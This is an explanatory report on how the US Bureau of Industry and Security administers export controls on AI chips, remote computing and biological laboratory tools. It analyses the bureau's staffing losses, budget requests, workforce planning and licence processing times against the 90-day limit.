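# Administering export controls on AI and biological tools: staff, expertise and compliance deadlines

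## What an export-control agency does, and which AI and biological tools it controls

An export license is a government's permission to send a stated item to a stated recipient abroad for a stated purpose. Most exports need none. Governments require licenses for a limited class of goods, software and technical knowledge that could help a foreign military or a weapons program, and they give the running of the system to an export-control agency. In the United States that agency is, for most commercial products, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department with 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

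BIS deals mainly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The same chip can train a translation model or a model for weapons design, and a machine that sorts cells for medical research can also produce data for a military biology program. Banning all exports of these items would stop much harmless trade, so the agency has to distinguish harmless sales from dangerous ones.

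BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under it. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on AI chips and models usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS cites two of the act's requirements: the United States must keep its lead in science and technology, and export rules must be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The regulations also apply after an item has left the country. A company may need a license to "reexport" a chip from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new owner within the same foreign country.

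### Why a control can attach to an item, a destination, a user or a use

Exporters first answer a few questions that BIS lists at the start of its rules: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any of the answers can make a license necessary.

The first step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under ECCN 3A090. They are classified mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A manufacturer can usually classify a chip from its own specifications.

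The same item carries different risks in different places, so BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5, which AI controls often refer to, consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporters can ship an item to some partner countries without a license even if BIS controls it tightly elsewhere.

A company in an embargoed country can easily get around a control based only on geography by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS wrote in the AI Diffusion Rule that Chinese companies had obtained chips this way. Controls on users address this problem. The best-known is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. For advanced chips, BIS also considers corporate ownership. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered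 in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group* (2026) describes BIS guidance confirming that this requirement still applied.

BIS also controls exports by intended use. It prohibits unlicensed exports of items subject to its rules to defined nuclear, missile, chemical-weapons and biological-weapons activities, so ordinary equipment that normally ships without a license can need one because of how the buyer intends to use it.

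Remote computing shows why regulators need this category. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS held in a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could therefore rent time on one in a third country. In November 2026 BIS narrowed that gap by requiring a license to export such chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. The control also covers a data center that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

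These four kinds of control require very different information. Officials and exporters can answer most questions about item and destination from a data sheet and a shipping address. For controls on users or uses, they need facts about the customer, such as who owns it or who rents its machines, and those facts can change after the sale.

### The four jobs

An export-control agency writes the rules, decides license applications, enforces the rules and explains them to companies. BIS divides this work between two branches. Export Administration writes rules, reviews applications and provides most of the guidance. Export Enforcement investigates violations and checks who really uses exported items.

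BIS can write rules faster than most US agencies because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. It still sometimes proposes a rule first. For its control on gene-synthesis software, it published a proposal in November 2020, received comments from four respondents and put the final rule in force eleven months later (Federal Register, 2021). For the AI controls, it has preferred interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2023) defended this practice by arguing that some security concerns cannot wait and that it can fix unintended effects in a later revision. BIS does not always write the rules itself. In announcing the remote-computing rule, BIS (2026) said that two other bodies had directed the work and written the text: the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the White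 House, and the Treasury.

A company that finds its shipment needs permission may first look for a license exception, a standing permission to export a controlled item without an individual license under stated conditions. One exception covers technical knowledge for making certain laboratory instruments, if the importer promises in writing not to pass it on to listed destinations. If no exception fits, the company applies for a license from BIS, which reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

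BIS sets a license review policy in advance for each kind of case. Under a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial," reviewers approve or deny the application unless they have a reason not to. Under a case-by-case policy, they start with no presumption. For some laboratory instruments, officials have to judge whether the export would make a significant contribution to another country's military potential, which is hard because hospitals and drug companies buy the same machines. BIS can change the review policy without changing the list of controlled items. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Such a change requires more judgment from licensing staff even if the number of applications stays the same.

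Guidance covers published answers to common questions, briefings, training and replies to individual companies. When BIS released its first AI chip controls in October 2022, its leaders gave a public briefing of about an hour that day, and the bureau trained the staff who would take questions. One company or trade group still complained in its comments that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule. The complaint matters because exporters make most of the decisions themselves. They classify their products, look into their customers and come to BIS only when they believe they must.

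BIS groups what its rules forbid under ten general prohibitions, and anyone who violates them, by mistake or deliberately, faces sanctions. Investigators look for violations through end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is at the location and with the user stated in the license. They also use shipping records. BIS requires exporters to file electronic shipment data for every controlled flow cytometer or mass spectrometer going to a country in Group D, whether or not the sale needs a license.

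Within Export Administration, different specialists handle AI and biology. *Biological Controls*, a presentation by three BIS division directors (Curtin, Johnston and Gonzalez), reproduces the branch's organization chart as of October 2024. The Office of National Security Controls includes the Information Technology Controls Division, whose director BIS named as the contact for its 2023 chip rule. The Chemical and Biological Controls Division, which handles the laboratory instruments, is in the separate Office of Nonproliferation and Foreign Policy Controls. The Regulatory Policy Division and the outreach staff are in a third office. Staff in the Emerging Technology Division, in a fourth office, look for technologies that may need controls in future.

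The agency's jobs create work for one another. BIS estimated that its laboratory-instrument rule alone would add about 1,170 license applications a year. Each license it grants can carry conditions that someone later has to check.

### What the United States controls, or has controlled

The table lists the five kinds of tool relevant to this report, with their Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). Remote computing has no ECCN because BIS controls it through rules on how the chips are used.

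| Tool | What the control covers | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips (3A090, 4A090) | AI chips above set performance levels, and computers that contain them | October 2022; revised from November 17, 2023 | None |
| Remote computing | Chips for data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or Group D:5 countries | November 19, 2026 | None |
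| Model weights (4E091) | The learned numbers that make up certain advanced AI models whose developers have not published them | January 13, 2025, with compliance due from May 15, 2025 | Removed November 19, 2026, after BIS had declined since May 2025 to enforce it |
| Laboratory instruments (3A069) | High-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of single cells, and mass spectrometers designed to analyze whole proteins | January 16, 2025 | None |
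| Gene-synthesis software (2D352) | Software for DNA-synthesis machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data | October 5, 2021 | None |

The model-weight control was law for 22 months, but in practice companies never had to obey it. On May 13, 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would have had to comply two days later.

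The two biological controls also differ in origin. The United States adopted the software control with the Australia Group, a forum of 42 countries and the European Union whose members keep a common list of items useful for chemical and biological weapons. BIS imposed the instrument control by its own rule. In *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), BIS expressed concern that the machines generate large biological datasets suitable for developing biological design tools. These tools are programs, usually AI models trained on biological data, that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts.

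### Effective dates and compliance dates

The model-weight entry has two starting dates. A rule becomes law on its effective date, but companies do not have to obey a given part of it until that part's later compliance date.

In a hypothetical case, BIS publishes a rule on March 1 that requires exporters to get a license before sending a certain sensor to Country X. The rule takes effect that day, with a compliance date of July 1. Companies have until then to read the binding text, work out which of their products it covers and apply for licenses. Shipping a sensor to Country X without a license would be legal on May 10 but a violation on July 2. The rule might also contain a savings clause, which would allow shipments already under way on July 1, such as a sensor at sea, to be delivered without a license if they arrived by a stated date.

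BIS has delayed compliance in several ways. It set the compliance date for most of the AI Diffusion Rule four months after the effective date, and allowed a year for a few security requirements. For its 2023 chip rule, it delayed the effective date itself, by 30 days for most provisions. However, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) announced the laboratory-instrument rule with immediate effect, and only goods already in transit had some extra weeks. An agency can also stay a rule after publishing it, which means formally suspending it for a stated time. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended a stay to January 10, 2027. The stayed rule would have applied Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.

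BIS accepted in 2023 that giving companies more time before a rule takes effect reduces confusion and improves compliance, but argued that delaying its October 2022 rule by six months would have let buyers in China stockpile the equipment the rule was meant to deny them.

The success of a system like this depends on whether the agency has enough staff to handle the applications, investigations and rule changes that its controls create. Those staff must know enough about chips, data centers, AI models and laboratory instruments to set the limits of the controls correctly and to notice when an applicant's account is wrong. Success also depends on whether phased deadlines help companies and the agency carry out a rule.

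## Counting the agency's staff and money

Judging whether BIS is large enough requires knowing its funded positions, headcount and workload, but published accounts often use one in place of another. Funded positions are the posts Congress pays for. Headcount is the number of people working in those posts, which is lower whenever some are vacant. Workload is how many applications, investigations and rule changes arise in a year and how many hours each one takes.

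An agency's staffing needs depend on how long each license application takes as well as how many it receives. Suppose it receives 30,000 applications a year and each takes an officer six hours, for a total of 180,000 hours. If an officer has 1,500 hours a year for casework, the agency needs 120 officers. If a new rule then doubles the average time per application, it needs 240 officers for the same number of applications. BIS counts its staff and cases but has not published the hours each case takes, so its figures can show whether staffing kept pace with the number of cases, but not whether it was sufficient.

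### Growth up to 2024

The longest consistent series of staffing and funding figures comes from GAO's 2025 audit. BIS had 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in fiscal year 2024. (A US fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.) Its annual funding rose by $97 million over the period, an increase of 104%, or 52% after inflation. About 60% of the increase came in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, including $22 million that Congress added after Russia invaded Ukraine.

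These totals make the growth in export-control staff look larger than it was. Of the 182 additional positions, 104 went to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, a new unit that tries to keep foreign adversaries' technology, such as Chinese software in cars, out of US supply chains. The office is part of BIS but does not license exports or investigate illegal ones. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, the licensing branch, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

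The combined staff of the two export-control branches grew by about 20% in eleven years. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of license applications BIS processed rose by 53%, from 24,782 to 37,943, and the number of parties it added to the Entity List each year rose from 185 to 465. Most of the activities GAO tabulated grew much faster than the staff, though some shrank. Companies' requests for BIS to classify a product, for instance, fell by a third.

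Not all of the 218 positions are available for licensing, because Export Administration has other duties. These include investigations under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. BIS opened a record 12 Section 232 investigations between January 2025 and June 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026).

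Comparisons with other governments need similar care. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit issues licenses but leaves enforcement to the customs authority, and Germany divides the work similarly between its licensing office, BAFA, and customs. BIS also handles enforcement, so comparing its whole staff with either office's would make it look better staffed than it is. Export Administration is a closer match, but the British and German offices also license military equipment, most of which the State Department handles in the US.

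### Three figures for the losses since 2024

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. It froze most hiring, dismissed some recent hires and offered paid leave to employees who agreed to resign. Three figures for the resulting staff losses appear in debates about export controls, and they are easy to confuse because all are close to 20%. The figure for the whole Commerce Department comes from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026). The figures for BIS and for Export Administration come from a Bloomberg investigation of April 2026, which Transport Topics also ran as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

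| Body | Loss | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 21% | Everyone who left in 2025, as a share of the average workforce that year |
| BIS | 101 people, or 19% | The net fall in headcount since 2024 |
| Export Administration | Nearly a fifth of 218 | People who left after March 2024, whether or not BIS replaced them |

The department-wide figure is the least useful for judging BIS, because GAO counted 9,521 departures across Commerce and did not give a separate number for BIS. The department also hired, so its headcount fell by about 14% over the year, from 48,804 to 42,084, rather than by 21%. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), which relied on the department's own reports and covered the period to January 10, 2026, put the net fall at 14.7%. Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless wrote in a July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026),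 that Commerce had "lost roughly 20% of its staff" and linked the loss to delays at BIS.

The BIS figure is better evidence because it comes from the government's Office of Personnel Management. If the loss of 101 people was 19% of the staff, BIS started with about 530. That fits GAO's 2025 audit, which found 52 of the 585 positions vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, leaving about 533 people at work. Subtracting the 101 leaves roughly 430 people, so about a quarter of the 585 positions that existed in 2024 were empty, up from 9%.

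The Export Administration figure rests on weaker evidence. Bloomberg's reporters compiled it from LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews, according to Transport Topics. It does not subtract new hires, so the branch may have shrunk by less than a fifth. But some of the 218 positions were already vacant, so the share of employees who left may be higher than a fifth.

A person familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that about half of the roughly 85 people in the supply-chain office had left. With the departures from Export Administration, that makes about 80 people. This total counts only departures and the 101 is a net fall, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that Export Enforcement accounted for only a small part of the loss.

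### Who left, and the argument over why

The losses were heaviest among senior staff. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration changed hands between the start of 2025 and April 2026, according to Transport Topics, and some had three holders in that time. At least 13 people at the level of division director or above retired, left or lost their jobs. Nine of them had worked at BIS for ten years or more, under presidents of both parties. They included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Below that level, at least 15 licensing officers left, along with several senior advisers and engineers.

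Export Administration also lacked a permanent head. The White House withdrew its nominee, Landon Heid, in 2025, and by April 2026 the acting head was due to move to another part of the department. Some senior officials were doing two jobs.

The International Policy Office had no staff left. The Biden administration had set it up to work on policy toward particular countries and to coordinate controls with allies. Its former employees had worked on controls against US adversaries, including those against Russia. Allies' cooperation matters for chips and laboratory instruments because if the United States refuses a buyer, that buyer may find a foreign supplier.

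Headcounts don't measure the expertise BIS lost through these departures. Timura and Toussaint (2026), lawyers who represent exporters, note in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that many career officials had spent decades at BIS and took "unique subject matter expertise and institutional memory" with them. They expect BIS to write simpler rules from now on, "by choice or necessity", and see an opening for companies to propose changes that long-serving officials would have resisted. Simpler rules would reduce the work for a smaller staff, but Timura and Toussaint warn that such rules may also cover far more transactions, each of which could need a license.

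The administration disputes that it drove out good people. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a person familiar with the bureau's operations said many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked. A White House spokesman said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" sensitive decisions had ended with President Trump's return. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, made the same criticism of past licensing in his testimony to Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), though his prepared text did not mention the departures.

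Critics blame the leadership. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House committee that oversees export controls, told Bloomberg that the problem was "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". Former Commerce officials spoke of "chaos" and "micromanaging" in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (November 2026).

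These accounts are more compatible than they sound. An official who objected to closer control from above might well have left, and a supporter of the administration would call that person disgruntled, while a critic would say the leadership had marginalized them. Government-wide data cannot show why BIS staff left. GAO found that 83% of those who left 22 large agencies in 2025 retired or resigned, but many of them had accepted the offer of paid leave under pressure to go, and GAO did not break down the reasons for Commerce, let alone BIS. The hiring freeze is a poor explanation for the empty posts because it allowed exemptions for national-security jobs.

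### From $191 million to a request for $450 million

The administration asked Congress for much more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) while the agency was losing staff. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* sought $303 million and 830 positions, up from $191 million and 585 positions in 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that the House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount. Its *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported that the Senate committee proposed $211 million.

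Congress settled on $235 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of 23%, and the request for fiscal 2027 is for $450 million and 1,077 positions (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). If Congress agreed, the budget would nearly double.

The House Appropriations Committee also supported this request. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* gives BIS the full $450 million while cutting the Commerce Department's overall funding by 8.8%. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, had urged the leaders of both chambers' appropriations committees to approve the increase. The House committee passed the bill by 32 votes to 28 and sent it to the full House on May 15, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). No later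 step could be confirmed. The bill still needed to pass both chambers and be signed by the president, and the fiscal year it was meant to fund began on October 1.

A larger budget helps only if BIS can hire. In April the person familiar with its operations told Bloomberg that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July. Some recruits had arrived by June, when Sheppard Mullin wrote that agents hired in fiscal 2026 were already working on cases. Whether the total reached 100 is unconfirmed. In his testimony on July 14, Kessler put the number of enforcement positions at 299 but did not say how many were filled. Two weeks later Warren asked BIS how many employees had left since January 20, 2025 and how many it had replaced. Even 100 recruits would only have returned headcount to about its 2024 level, and new agents would not have replaced the licensing officers and directors who left.

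### Why most new posts go to enforcement

Most of the money Congress has already added to BIS's budget went to enforcement. The enforcement budget rose from about $86 million in 2024 to $122 million in 2026, which accounts for $36 million of BIS's $44 million increase. Enforcement positions rose by 52, from 247 to 299, far fewer than the "hundreds" of new roles Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg's figure would fit the larger increase BIS had requested.

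The 2027 request also emphasizes enforcement. Kessler asked for $301 million and 669 positions for enforcement, 370 more positions than in 2026. The added positions would be 290 agents, 57 analysts and 23 support specialists, according to the breakdowns in Sheppard Mullin and Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Some of the agents would be stationed abroad, where the number of officers would grow from 25 to 65.

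The request would give Export Administration 38 engineers and technical experts, and 40 analysts for the Section 232 tariff program. The engineers' work would include "licensing determinations", in which they establish whether an item that a suspect has already shipped needed a license, so that agents can bring a case. These determinations don't help companies waiting for permission to export, and Sheppard Mullin found nothing in the request aimed at the backlog of applications.

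BIS's main justification for hiring more agents is their caseload. According to its 2026 budget request, each field agent handled 23 cases on average, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handled 6 to 10. BIS expected 193 more agents to bring its average down to that range. This is roughly right, since spreading the cases of about 150 agents over 343 gives about ten each. But it assumes the total number of cases would stay the same, and one reason to hire more agents is to find more cases.

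Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also argued that the agents would pay for themselves, telling Congress that each brings in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines every year. That is true only in some years. BIS put average penalties at more than $3.3 million per agent per year since 2012, but that period includes a $1.19 billion case against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and a $300 million penalty against the disk-drive maker Seagate. In fiscal 2024, BIS imposed about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, or less than $80,000 per agent, while the positions it wanted to add would have cost about $470,000 each. Penalties rose to $324 million in 2025, by Kessler's count, so the argument depends on winning a very large case every year or two.

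The administration planned to reduce the work of licensing. In the 2026 request, BIS wrote that it would create a "leaner organization" within Export Administration, drop unnecessary license requirements and concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest transactions. This could succeed, since fewer officers could give more time to difficult cases involving AI chips if BIS stopped requiring licenses for low-risk sales to allies. But in the same document, BIS predicted that Export Administration's workload would "continue to grow considerably", citing new powers over services that Americans provide to foreign militaries and more reviews of foreign investment. The number of staff then fell before BIS had made any large reduction in license requirements.

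Supporters of a larger budget have sometimes overlooked this imbalance. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* backed the 2026 increase and noted that Export Administration had 218 employees to review more than 30,000 applications a year. But the request offered that branch only 19 new positions, all to support enforcement. The gap affects companies in more ways than license delays. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes ways to keep the burden on companies manageable. A company that cannot get an answer about an ambiguous rule is more likely to break it by accident, which then takes up an investigator's time.

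### The workforce plan BIS has not made

GAO criticized BIS for being unable to say how many people it needs, but did not give a number itself. Federal guidance calls for agencies to plan their workforce two to three years ahead. The plan starts with a list of what the staff do, how often they do each task and how long it takes. The agency uses this list to work out how many people it will need and with what skills, compares that with its current staff, and decides whom to hire or train. BIS's plan would have to distinguish a routine application from one for a large shipment of AI chips, and an engineer who understands chips from one who understands mass spectrometers.

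In its last such assessment, in 2016, BIS measured its tasks and the time they took, and recommended a plan for growth from fiscal 2018 through 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in any budget request after fiscal 2017. Officials could not explain what happened to it because the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS later hired a contractor to estimate the needs of the supply-chain office but did not do the same for licensing or enforcement.

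BIS officials told GAO that they plan only one year at a time because of "volatility in the fiscal environment". Their concern was reasonable, since Congress gave BIS $68 million less than it requested for 2026. But an uncertain budget is also a reason to identify the most important posts. With a longer-term plan, BIS could have told Congress what work it would leave undone at $235 million and which staff who left in 2025 it most urgently needed to replace.

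In March 2024, BIS produced a document that it called a workload assessment and told GAO that the numbers were based on a staffing model. When GAO asked for the underlying analysis, BIS did not supply the model. It also did not document how it had arrived at the number of positions in its annual requests.

The 2026 request included too few engineering posts to maintain BIS's ratio of technical staff to investigators. BIS had 33 technical staff supporting about 150 investigators, which it described as a ratio of one to five. It wanted 193 more agents and said that at least 19 more technical staff would "maintain a similar personnel ratio". Adding 19 would have resulted in 52 technical staff for 343 agents, or about one to 6.6. Keeping the ratio at one to five would have required about 36 more technical staff. The shortfall would also affect licensing if managers covered it by borrowing engineers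 who review applications.

In 2026 Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger" but requested slightly more than twice its existing number of positions. A tenfold increase would have meant about 3,000 positions.

The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to develop a long-term workforce plan. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not intend to respond further, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

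## Processing license applications on time

A staff shortage affects exporters mainly by making them wait longer for a license. US rules limit that wait to 90 days, but some events pause the count, and BIS and exporters disagree about how well the agency meets the limit.

### The 90-day procedure

Suppose an American company needs a license to send AI servers to a university in another country. The company applies online, and the official processing time starts when BIS registers the application. If something crucial is missing and BIS cannot get it, BIS returns the application "without action". A company that refiles starts again at day one, so its total wait can be much longer than the official time for either application.

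BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the regulations on license applications, sets a time limit for each step.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Review by other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time for a department to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
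| Time for a department to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time for a department to appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

In the first nine days, BIS checks that the company has classified the servers correctly and asks for any missing documents. It then settles the case itself or refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. A department can tell BIS in advance that it does not need to see certain types of application. Some cases also go to a specialist group drawn from several departments, such as the Shield, which deals with exports that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

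Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give the legal basis. If it does not answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. When the departments agree, the company should get an answer in about 39 days.

When the reviewing departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides after considering each department's recommendation. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at the assistant secretary level decide by majority vote. Further appeals go to a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and then to the president.

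The time limits for these steps add up to 90 days, the longest a case should take if it goes through every appeal. Very few cases do. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, or 1.6% of the applications BIS processed, and the Advisory Committee reviewed 45, or 0.1%, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. For nearly all other applications, 39 days is a fairer standard than 90.

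The 90-day clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to send information or accept conditions. It also stops for pre-license checks, in which officials find out whether a foreign buyer is genuine, and for certain consultations with foreign governments and notices to Congress. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports only 54 completed pre-license checks that year, so they cannot account for many delays. Government shutdowns and policy reviews by BIS's own leaders are not listed as reasons to stop the clock, so an application on hold for either reason keeps using up its 90 days.

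A department that misses its deadline loses its say in the decision, but BIS faces no comparable consequence for missing the 90-day limit. The application is not approved automatically, so the company has to keep waiting.

BIS was missing another of its deadlines long before the recent staff losses. When a company asks how the regulations classify its product, BIS is supposed to answer within 14 days. In fiscal 2023 it closed 3,700 of these requests, taking 201 days on average. A company that wanted an official classification before applying for a license could therefore expect to wait more than six months to apply.

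### Processing times since 2020

BIS processed 37,943 license applications in fiscal 2023, in an average of 38 days each. It approved 85%, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. In calendar 2025 it processed about 30,500, in an average of 62 days each. The fiscal 2020 figures come from *Export enforcement measures on the rise* and the fiscal 2021 figures from *Export enforcement measures see big jump*, both by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The 2022 average processing time comes from testimony by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, as reported by the South China Morning Post.

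| Year | Applications processed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 23 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 26 |
| 2022 | – | About 40 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | – | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 |

Processing was slowing well before 2025. BIS handled almost the same number of applications in 2020 and 2023, but the average processing time rose by two thirds. The largest increase came between fiscal 2023 and calendar 2024, when Export Administration still had its full 218 positions. In 2025 the average rose by only two days.

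Critics of the current leadership usually leave out the 2024 figure. In the July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren called the change from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025 "a stark increase" and asked whether reduced staffing was the cause. She also asked BIS for its 2024 annual report. The 2024 figure has its own weakness, because it appears only as a comparison in the 2025 report, which BIS published under its new leadership and which does not explain why 2024 was so much slower than 2023.

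The 90-day limit applies to every license application, so thousands of cases could run over it even if the average is 62 days. BIS wrote that it had processed licenses "expeditiously" in 2025 because its 62-day average was well under the limit.

The average is also a poor guide to how long applications for AI chips take. In fiscal 2023, nearly half of all applications were for military items or firearms whose licensing BIS had taken over from the State Department: 12,328 for the main group of military goods, such as aircraft parts, and 6,107 for firearms and related items. Applications for China took about 77 days in 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications. Chip applications could therefore become very slow without changing the overall average much.

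The average also leaves out applications that are still pending. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications in a year, decides 90 of them in 30 days each and leaves the other 10 undecided at the end of the year. Its average for the year is 30 days. If it decides the remaining 10 the following year, after 400 days each, they raise the following year's average instead.

Britain publishes the share of license applications decided within set periods, which is more useful than a single average because it shows exporters how common long waits are. For 2022, the Department for Business and Trade's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2024) reported that officials reached a first decision on 62% of standard applications within 20 working days and on 89% within 60.

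### What exporters report

Industry surveys report much longer waits than BIS's figures do. Data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from members including Intel and AMD showed that licenses for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the association complained that licensing delays were undermining US competitiveness. A person familiar with BIS's operations replied that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If that is correct, the 76-day average comes from sensitive cases rather than ordinary trade with allies.

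CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a survey that the think tank ran between January and March 2026. Of the companies that answered, 56% reported average review times above 180 days, and a third reported averages of 300 days or more. Only 22% had averages within the 90-day limit. Companies whose main markets included China had a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others.

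The CSIS survey received only 31 usable responses, and its two medians cover 20 and 7 companies. If the same 27 companies answered the question on average times, 56% would be 15 companies. About two thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and nearly all were large. They received the survey from trade associations that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to respond. CSIS acknowledges these biases. It also could not separate waits for licenses to export to China from waits for licenses to export to allied countries.

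The US-China Business Council, whose members do business in China, surveyed companies in July 2026. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that licenses had been pending for at least three months at 66% of the companies and for one to two years at 31%. More than half said that BIS used to decide comparable applications in one to three months. The survey had 31 respondents, and only about 20 answered some of the questions.

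BIS's 62-day figure is an average over applications, while CSIS averaged each company's applications separately and the council counted companies with at least one slow case. A company with 200 quick approvals and one application stuck for a year would count among the council's 31%. The surveys therefore do not refute BIS's average. They are better evidence that some chip companies and exporters to China wait far longer than 90 days, which BIS's report does not mention.

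Companies also complained that they could not find out the status of their applications. Only 8% of CSIS's respondents called BIS "very responsive", and several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to get this information. Smaller exporters are less able to pay for that. BIS reported that one of its offices answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before. But that office gives general advice, and some of the additional inquiries may have come from companies asking about late licenses.

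### Estimating the backlog and the workload

BIS does not publish the number of pending applications, but multiplying the number of decisions in a year by the average wait in days, then dividing by 365, gives an estimate. Similarly, if ten customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, about five are inside at any time.

BIS had an estimated 3,960 applications pending in 2023 (38,000 decisions × 38 days ÷ 365) and 5,180 in 2025 (30,500 × 62 ÷ 365). The estimated backlog was about 30% larger in 2025, even though BIS decided a fifth fewer cases.

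This method assumes that BIS decides applications about as fast as they arrive, which it probably did not do in 2025. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses that year, while the person familiar with BIS's operations said applications fell by 15%. A 25% fall to 30,500 implies about 40,700 decisions in 2024. If BIS also received about 40,700 applications in 2024, a 15% fall would mean about 34,600 in 2025. That is some 4,100 more than it decided, as many as the whole backlog of 2023. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small difference between two rounded figures from anonymous sources. BIS could remove the uncertainty by publishing how many applications it received, as Warren has asked it to do.

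Lower headcount alone may not explain the longer waits, because the number of applications per employee appears to have barely changed. With 218 people in Export Administration, the 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023 come to 174 per employee. If a fifth of them left, about 174 people remained, and the 30,500 applications in 2025 come to 175 per employee.

The staff figures are approximate. The 218 were funded positions, some of them vacant. Departures continued into 2026, so more than 174 people may have been at work during much of 2025. Many employees in the branch do not review licenses.

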